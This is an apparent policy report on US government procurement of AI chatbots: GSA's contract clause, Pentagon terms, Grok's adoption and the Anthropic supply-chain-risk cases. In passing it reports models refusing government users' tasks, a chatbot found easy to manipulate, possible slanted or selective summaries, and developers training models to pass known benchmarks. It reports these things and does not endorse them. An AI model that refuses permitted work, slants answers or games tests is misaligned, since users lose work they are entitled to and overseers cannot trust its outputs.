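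On 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline, GSA published the most detailed attempt to apply the rules. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles. It restored the reference to DEI and left out the exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see. A supplier that openly disclosed a slant could therefore have complied with Trump's order but still broken its contract.

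The draft would also have given agencies a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company that forbade the use of its model for domestic surveillance, for example, could not have relied on that policy to turn an agency down. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model to comply, but they might have had to loosen its system prompt or filters.

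The draft allowed the government to test a supplier's AI at any time using the government's own benchmarks (standard sets of questions), which it could keep secret. It could test for bias, falsehoods and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase GSA did not define.

GSA had planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule quickly. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed this to a later update and extended the comment period to 3 April. GSA then published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

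Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that the June draft pulled back from the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. The draft also capped what a supplier could owe for removing its model, and required the government to give written notice and time to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) noted that the revisions dropped the reference to DEI. But Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, thought the terms on unbiased AI were the only ones that had become stricter.

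Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the draft and that the principles were among the industry's complaints. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted GSA to ask only for "commercially reasonable efforts" and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for a model's answers. The group was right that responsibility is shared, because an agency can slant a balanced model with its own system prompt or documents.

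GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explained that GSA had used a "class deviation", which lets it change its contract terms before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that it would take effect on 19 October.

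| Issue | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas"; no intentional partisan judgements | No direct requirement |
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notice of changes that materially increase bias | Within seven days | Within seven days |
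| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA mostly gave up on the neutrality requirement, which had been the hardest part to turn into a contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" and told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

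Agencies can still ask suppliers for documents and testing methods related to the two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality. More importantly, GSA cannot cancel an executive order by editing a clause, and OMB still requires every new order for a language model to include terms on both principles. GSA's clause covers truth-seeking fairly well but contains no promise of neutrality, so a cautious contracting officer would probably have to add one.

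### The Pentagon's own rules

Hegseth set a separate policy for the military in the AI strategy he issued in January 2026. He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts.

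The demand for objectivity covers a model's answers, while the demand for lawful use covers what the supplier lets the military do with the model. A model could therefore be neutral about abortion but refuse to help choose a target, or it could refuse nothing and still be badly slanted or, like some versions of Grok, too quick to agree with the user.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its objectivity benchmarks, which were due in April, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok was tested against them before it joined GenAI.mil in August, or what score it would have needed. The lawful-use policy is easier to trace, since The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* quoted similar wording from the announcement of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks.

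OMB's memo exempts national security systems, which under federal law include classified systems and those used for such purposes as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Grok's work inside Maven on the top-secret network is therefore exempt. Whether GenAI.mil is exempt is less clear, because staff use it for ordinary office work as well as more sensitive tasks, and routine administrative software generally doesn't count as a national security system.

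### What the July 2025 contracts contain

The Intercept, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's contracts with xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the original July 2025 agreements and later amendments but mentions no clause on political bias. That isn't surprising, since the Pentagon announced the last of the awards nine days before Trump signed his order. The awards were also "other transaction" agreements, which the law does not treat as ordinary procurement contracts, so it is unclear whether OMB's required terms would apply to them even now.

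The agreements are more specific about cooperation. The companies promised to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform, join simulated crises and comment on the Pentagon's AI plans. In return, they could receive sensitive material, including briefings on military operations and sets of test questions for military uses. But a developer that sees the questions in advance can prepare its model for them, and a good score may then be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

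The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this kind of self-reporting a conflict of interest. Earlier, when the Pentagon announced the awards, she said that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military systems and cited Grok's antisemitic posts as evidence of the risks of going without it, according to the institute. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has questioned whether the Pentagon has access to the data it would need for proper checks, because many of these systems are proprietary.

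The clearest wording on refusals concerns OpenAI rather than xAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually called it a mistake. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to, and it is even weaker evidence of what xAI agreed to.

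The government redacted much of the text that would help settle the question. In the version OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026, it left a heading about testing and refining the models but redacted all the text beneath it, as well as an entire section called "System Oversight". The papers released for xAI and Google have no such section. The government had not yet released xAI's agreement for classified networks, where such a section would most likely appear, so it is unclear whether xAI faces less oversight.

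### Buying Grok, step by step

Suppose a contracting officer at a civilian agency wants to buy Grok in December 2026 to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed environmental rule. OMB's memo applies because the agency is buying a language model for unclassified work. A politically biased summary could make one side's arguments look weaker.

The officer first asks for the four basic items. xAI should have little trouble supplying the acceptable use policy, which it had already attached to its terms on the GSA schedule in 2025. The model card may be less informative. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" on its model's values. A brief card might still satisfy OMB, which set no minimum length and noted that suppliers seldom produce all three kinds of card. If the agency buys through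 a reseller, xAI has no direct contract with the agency, so the reseller may have to get these documents from xAI.

The officer then decides whether to ask for more. OMB suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A tool that summarises comments on a contested rule needs both, so the officer would be wise to request the system prompt for the government version of Grok and any results from bias tests. The agency can also use the answers to compare Grok with rival offers if it says so in the solicitation.

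OMB does not check the reply. The agency must decide whether it has enough information to conclude that Grok complies, and the memo sets no pass mark. The officer probably isn't an AI specialist and would need help from the agency's technical staff. They could run a simple test by asking Grok to summarize equal numbers of comments for and against an invented rule, then checking whether the summaries treat both sides alike.

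An undated copy of xAI's commercial terms forbids customers to use tools to "benchmark any Services", which could have made testing difficult. GSA's new clause allows the government to run automated assessments. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, but contracting officers decide whether to change existing contracts. An officer therefore needs to check that the clause is in the contract before relying on it.

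Once employees start using Grok, they should have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The officer would then have to work out what counts as a failure.

| What happens | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| xAI won't provide one of the four basic items | The offer falls short of OMB's minimum |
| Grok misstates one comment | Employees report the error, but a single mistake hardly proves a lack of "reasonable efforts" |
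| xAI secretly instructs Grok to favour one party | A clear breach, if the officer added a neutrality term |
| xAI openly gives Grok the same instruction | Possibly allowed under the neutrality principle, though false answers would still conflict with truth-seeking |
| xAI knows that an update has made Grok much more biased but waits a month to tell the agency | A breach of the seven-day notice rule |

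A rogue employee's change to the prompt, like the one xAI blamed in May 2025, doesn't fit exactly into any of these rows. xAI could argue that it never intended the slant. The agency would have a stronger case if xAI then took too long to report the change or refused to undo it.

The agency has the clearest grounds to end the contract for default if xAI refuses to correct a breach. Under GSA's clause, xAI could then owe removal costs of up to 25% of the order, which is $250,000 on a $1 million order but about ten cents on an order at the 42-cent OneGov price. Losing the customer and having a default on its record when bidding for other contracts would matter far more to xAI than these costs.

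### How well do the criticisms hold up?

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. If an analyst asks Grok why birth rates are falling and the answer ends with a paragraph on the need for larger families, reviewers might disagree about whether that paragraph is ideology or useful context. McSherry worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and use the label to reject a supplier.

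One argument for the vague wording is that a precise definition would have to specify the neutral answer to every disputed question, and researchers who measure political bias don't agree on where the centre is. The order avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on hidden, intentional slant, which is fairly easy to recognise once found. The argument is weaker for GSA's clause, which lets the government test Grok's outputs for ideological content without having to show that xAI intended any.

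Hickok's other objection, that OMB lets suppliers evaluate themselves, is fair because a company chooses which tests to run and has little reason to volunteer bad results. Disclosure has some advantages over testing. Users found the February 2025 instruction protecting Musk and Trump by obtaining Grok's prompt, whereas a test would have caught it only if it included questions on the right subject. OMB requires only disclosure, but an agency also needs testing, because nothing in the prompt showed that Grok 4 would look up Musk's opinions.

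ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, argued that government testing by undisclosed methods would leave companies open to arbitrary termination and discourage small firms from seeking government work. However, there is a reason for secrecy, since a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass. According to Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, the June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against a supplier. That seems a sensible compromise, because a company about to lose a contract needs to see the evidence.

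The order's text largely supports the complaint that it takes a political side. DEI is the only ideology it names, and it defines DEI to include concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The definition could also make the order's two principles conflict. If a user asked whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful model would mention experiments in which researchers sent out matching CVs under different names, but an official who took the definition literally might treat that answer as DEI.

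The neutrality rule covers ideological dogmas in general, and OMB and GSA have removed DEI from their wording. The rules as written are therefore less one-sided than they were in July 2025, but an official who wants to use them mainly against left-leaning models can still cite the order.

Enforcement could still depend on whom the administration favours. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that even the final clause could help an administration "advance a certain political agenda" with its suppliers, although he thought it left less room for this than the earlier drafts. Discretion is normal in federal buying, and a supplier that loses a contract for default can challenge the decision in court. A rival can protest if an agency ignores the requirements in its own solicitation.

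These protections mostly help companies that the government treats too harshly. If an agency is too lenient with a supplier the president likes, the supplier won't complain, rivals may have no award to contest, and the public has no right to enforce the order. OMB's inaction on Grok could be an example, but it is weak evidence of favouritism because OMB doesn't seem to have acted against any other company's model under these rules either.

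### Has any supplier broken the rules?

No agency appears to have publicly found a supplier in breach of the Unbiased AI Principles. In the Senate, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, criticised some of Grok's answers, but he wasn't ruling on a contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic wasn't about political bias.

The lack of public findings doesn't prove that every model has complied. OMB told agencies to collect employees' reports of bad outputs but did not tell them to publish any. An agency could receive a complaint about Grok, ask xAI to correct the problem and close the matter without the public knowing. Public Citizen has requested OMB's records on Grok, including its messages with xAI and any final decisions it sent to GSA or the Pentagon.

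## Can the government refuse a supplier because of its owner's conduct or views?

Federal agencies can refuse a supplier over conduct that affects its work, such as breaking the law, handling data carelessly or failing to control its own product, even if the owner caused the trouble. They generally can't punish a supplier for its owner's political views, for example by taking work away because the owner criticised officials or backed the other party. Some cases fall in between, because an owner's words can also be a reason to doubt that the company will deliver. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about such a case, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

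### Lawful reasons to refuse a supplier

Before awarding an ordinary contract, a contracting officer must find that the company is "responsible". Under federal law, this means it has the money and skill to do the work, has performed well before, and has a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Officers have wide discretion and mostly look at problems such as fraud judgments, unpaid taxes and failed contracts. The decision applies only to that contract, so a company rejected by one officer can still win work from another.

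Suspension and debarment are bans that apply across the government. Debarment usually lasts up to three years. Its grounds include fraud, bribery, serious failures to perform, and anything else grave enough to cast doubt on the company's present responsibility. Suspension is temporary, while an investigation or court case continues. Officials are supposed to use both to protect the government, not to punish, and they have to let the company respond.

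The debarment rules also let officials attribute a shareholder's or executive's misconduct to the company only if that person was acting for the company, or if the company knew of the misconduct or approved it. A company could therefore be debarred because its owner signed false invoices, but generally not because the owner behaved badly at a political rally.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover companies and officials. A company has a conflict if it has seen rivals' confidential information, helped write the requirements it is bidding on, or would be judging its own work. The contracting officer must remove or reduce the conflict, but needs hard facts rather than suspicion to exclude a bidder. Officials commit a crime if they work on matters that affect their own finances. After they leave, they can never represent a company to the government on a specific contract they worked on substantially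 while in office.

Musk was a "special government employee", a category for temporary officials. The rule against giving contracts to businesses owned by government employees is looser for this group, and he had left by the time the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract in July 2025. The permanent ban could stop him from lobbying for a particular contract, but someone else could still lobby for xAI.

The government can also exclude technology suppliers on security grounds through a supply-chain risk designation, as it did with Anthropic.

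Fewer of these rules apply to prototype agreements like the ones the Pentagon signed with both companies in July 2025.

| Rule | Ordinary contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility test | Required before award | Not required, but officials can check the same things |
| Suspension and debarment | Block new awards | Probably block them too, under a parallel rule for non-procurement deals |
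| Company conflicts of interest | The officer must remove or reduce them | No automatic rule, but the agreement can include one |
| Personal conflicts of interest | Criminal law applies | Criminal law applies |
| Ban on obtaining rivals' bid information | Applies | Applies, because Congress extended it to these agreements |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Applies to certain technology | Less clear, because the statutes are about procurement |

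The Pentagon can also decline to sign a prototype agreement without making any finding about the company. That gives officials more freedom than they have with an ordinary contract, but the Constitution still applies.

### What the First Amendment forbids

The main protection for contractors comes from two Supreme Court cases decided in 1996. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a trash hauler in Kansas criticised the county board, which then ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work in retaliation for speech on public issues. Judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a buyer, as they do for public employees under the 1968 case *Pickering*.

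*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* is closer to Musk's situation because the company lost city work over its owner's politics. The owner of an Illinois towing firm refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported his opponent. The city then removed the firm from its list for assigning towing jobs. The Court held that a city can't demand political loyalty from a contractor unless the work reasonably requires it, which towing cars doesn't.

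A contractor has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the decision. Officials can still win by proving they would have made the same decision even without the speech. An agency that hated Musk's politics but had also found a serious security flaw in Grok could therefore lawfully reject it.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York financial regulator had pushed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like, but they can't threaten companies into punishing it on their behalf.

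The law is less settled for a company bidding for the first time. In *Umbehr*, the Court expressly left open whether bidders with no existing government business could sue, and appeals courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit refused protection to such a firm in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), while the Fifth Circuit allowed a new bidder to sue in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). A new bidder also has trouble proving motive, because an official who quietly leaves it off a shortlist creates little evidence of one.

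xAI was close to being a newcomer in July 2025, when GSA dropped its planned Grok deal. It now has agreements with both GSA and the Pentagon, so it would have a much stronger claim if officials ended them over something Musk said.

### Which complaints against xAI could justify refusal?

The safest reasons for refusing a supplier concern its product. An agency could refuse Grok because xAI repeatedly lost control of the chatbot's instructions, because Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, or because government testers found Grok easy to manipulate. It could also refuse a chatbot that produces antisemitic text. xAI might argue that Grok's answers are protected expression, but an agency choosing a tool for its own staff can decide what the tool should write.

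Complaints that xAI broke the law could count against its integrity, but most are still unproven. A criminal conviction under the Clean Air Act bars a company from federal contracts it would carry out at the offending site, but the NAACP's suit over the gas turbines is civil. The October rulings only allowed that suit to continue. If xAI lost, a contracting officer could consider the judgment, but would need to explain why a missing air permit makes the company unfit to supply a chatbot.

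Evidence that Musk obtained rivals' bid information while in government and passed it to xAI could be enough to cancel an award, including a prototype agreement. Elizabeth Warren's letters have raised the possibility that he did this, but so far have not established it.

Refusing xAI because Musk endorsed Alternative for Germany, made a gesture that looked like a Nazi salute or spent heavily on Republican candidates would penalise political expression. House Democrats were free to accuse him of "extremist predilections" in a letter, but if a contracting officer repeated that phrase in a rejection notice, it would be xAI's best evidence that the government had refused it because of Musk's views.

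The clearest threat to Musk's rights came in June 2025. Days after Musk attacked the president's tax and spending bill, Trump suggested ending Musk's government contracts. If Trump had ended them because of that criticism, SpaceX would have had a claim much like the trash hauler's. Trump said that ending the contracts would save money, but the government would have had to show that it would have cancelled them even without the criticism.

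Musk's threat during the same quarrel to decommission the Dragon spacecraft is different because it concerned both politics and whether SpaceX would keep supplying a service that NASA needed. An agency could reasonably consider it when judging how far to rely on him. He retracted the threat within hours, so it is a poor reason for a permanent ban, but it is still a fair reason to have a second supplier.

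### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

Anthropic was well established in government before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The company had a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received one of the Pentagon's four AI awards. Throughout this period, its terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

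In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

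The private emails stayed polite, but the argument also became public. Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for firm limits on these uses, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. On 24 February, Hegseth met him and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the term. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security.

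Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" run by "leftwing nut jobs" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He mocked its leaders' "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

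Agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the personnel office blocked access, and the Treasury announced it was ending all use. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the order. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

The formal paperwork came afterwards and relied on a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

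### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two statutes with similar wording but different reach.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence policy act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
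| What they might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court that reviews it | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Both require the government to find that nothing less intrusive would work. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either, in September 2025.

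Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war.

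### The California ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She reviewed the section 3252 designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

The government argued that the dispute was over contract terms and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei was discussing how far the government should go in using powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern. She cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can't avoid the First Amendment by targeting a company's business relationships.

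Her evidence of motive came largely from what the officials had written. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology in the same posts that announced the penalties. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin didn't accept this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and nobody had mentioned a designation until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company the designation.

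Lin declined to use the balancing test from *Umbehr*, which applies when the government acts as a buyer, because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract by ordering other companies to boycott Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. At the hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

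Lin also examined the claim that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't change a deployed model, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude, it has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government dropped the claim but maintained that a new version could contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update, so this didn't set Anthropic apart.

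She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting, and that section 3252 was aimed at covert attacks rather than open disagreement over terms. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly free" to choose its own AI supplier. Four days later, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT, but not Claude, to GenAI.mil.

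Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good argument for buying from someone else, but it doesn't justify telling unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that no statute authorised that order.

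### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the company's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad.

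Both examples are weaker than they sound. Lin's order describes one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other example, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. Even so, a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions while troops are in the field.

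The case depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without having a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference.

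The majority answered the point about fixed models by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The military will need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. This is the Pentagon's best argument, because testing a new version can't reveal everything its developer has built into it.

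On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice, because the company was later able to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it refers to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She thought the majority was treating a company's open enforcement of its terms as a security threat. Any replacement for Anthropic would then know that it had to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

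The two courts' legal conclusions are compatible. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The courts' accounts of the motive are harder to reconcile, because the same official signed both designations at the same time. The majority's explanation is simple and fits the sequence of demand, deadline and refusal. It also explains why Anthropic had kept its government work through years of campaigning for AI regulation. But it doesn't explain why Michael's memo about security included the company's behavior in the press.

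Lin's explanation fits the memo and the insults better. But Anthropic's refusal and its public campaign happened together, so she had to infer how the Pentagon would have responded to a quiet refusal. Most likely, Anthropic lost the contract because it refused the term, and the penalties went so much further because it had argued in public. The majority could largely avoid the question of why the penalties went further because it was reviewing only the section 4713 exclusion, not the president's ban or the boycott.

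### What happens next in the courts

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

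Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. The section 4713 designation remains in force. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. A win on rehearing would clear Anthropic's name and let it compete for Pentagon work again, but it wouldn't restore the business Anthropic has lost.

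Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may hesitate to publicise disputes with the Pentagon. If so, the public will hear less about what the military asks AI companies to allow.

### Anthropic and xAI compared

The Wall Street Journal published the government's internal warnings about Grok on 27 February 2026, the day that Trump and Hegseth banned Anthropic.

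| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' stated reason | It refused "all lawful uses" and could restrict or alter its model | It accepted the Pentagon's terms and was a leading American developer |
| Evidence of risk | A four-page memo, some refused requests, and an executive's question about an operation | A classified NSA study, a critical GSA report, memos from Pentagon staff, and repeated public failures |
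| Process | Public ban first, written findings later, and a chance to respond after that | Government tests and internal warnings, then approval by senior officials |
| Result | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain | Use in targeting software and on GenAI.mil |

The evidence against xAI's product was stronger. Government reviewers had found Grok too compliant and easy to manipulate, whereas Lin noted that government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. But the Pentagon cared less about which chatbot was safer than about finding suppliers that would not limit what it did, and by that standard xAI was the better choice.

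The processes differed even more. Officials who approved Grok had at least some test results, although they published none. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation before Michael had written the risk assessment that was supposed to justify it. His notices to Congress left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures, according to Lin. A careful process would probably have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, though the Pentagon could still have decided to drop the model.

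### Did political favour make the difference?

In a message to employees that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits. Musk had spent heavily to help elect Trump, while Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris.

The best evidence for this view is that Trump called Anthropic "radical left", which he had no need to do if he was worried only about a contract term. Officials also treated doubts about the two companies very differently. They banned Anthropic across the government because they distrusted its intentions, but allowed Grok into sensitive work despite specific warnings from their own staff.

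However, politics doesn't explain the list of approved suppliers very well. The Pentagon also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and other companies that had no special tie to Trump. It made its first award to xAI while Trump and Musk were feuding. It also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which officials would have had little reason to do if they only wanted to keep the president's opponents out. In April, the White House was also discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

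Willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms therefore seems to explain who got contracts, while politics helps to explain how harshly officials treated the company that refused. A better test would be how the Pentagon treated a supplier friendly to Trump that insisted on the same two limits. If it merely declined to buy from that supplier, the charge of favouritism would look much stronger. Musk's xAI is not such a case because it accepted the terms, and no other case exists.

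The Pentagon's argument about control deserves serious consideration, whatever its officials' motives. A military that builds its planning around one model depends on the company that trains the next version. It can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, testing each version and keeping the old one until the new one passes. These precautions are useful with any developer. They also make a designation harder to justify, because the statute allows one only when less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument to the appeals judges, saying the Pentagon could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

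### Would the argument also reach Musk?

Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the statute, an owner who adjusts Grok's answers could also be a supply-chain risk, whatever his reasons. The statute covers "any person", and changing how a model responds is a way to "arrange, operate, or control" it. After Musk complained about the public Grok's answer on political violence, xAI changed Grok's instructions. The same change to a government version would fit the definition.

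A slanted answer could be more dangerous than a refusal, because an officer may never notice if Grok leaves half the evidence out of a summary. If Claude declines to help plan a strike, the officer knows at once and can use something else. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term does not protect against slanted answers.

It is unknown how much power Musk has over the Pentagon's Grok. If xAI delivers a fixed copy to classified networks, as Anthropic did, he could affect it only through later versions, but he could affect it much faster if xAI can edit the system prompt on GenAI.mil. Jewish House Democrats asked about this in 2025, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered.

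The statute allows an agency head to exclude a risky supplier but doesn't require it, so Musk's critics can't use it to remove Grok while the administration wants to keep it. A later president could use it against Musk, or Trump could after another quarrel. Officials would only need to cite xAI's control over Grok and avoid mentioning Musk's opinions. A court that followed the September ruling might defer to the officials, even if his opinions were the real reason. Musk therefore has an interest in Anthropic winning its case.

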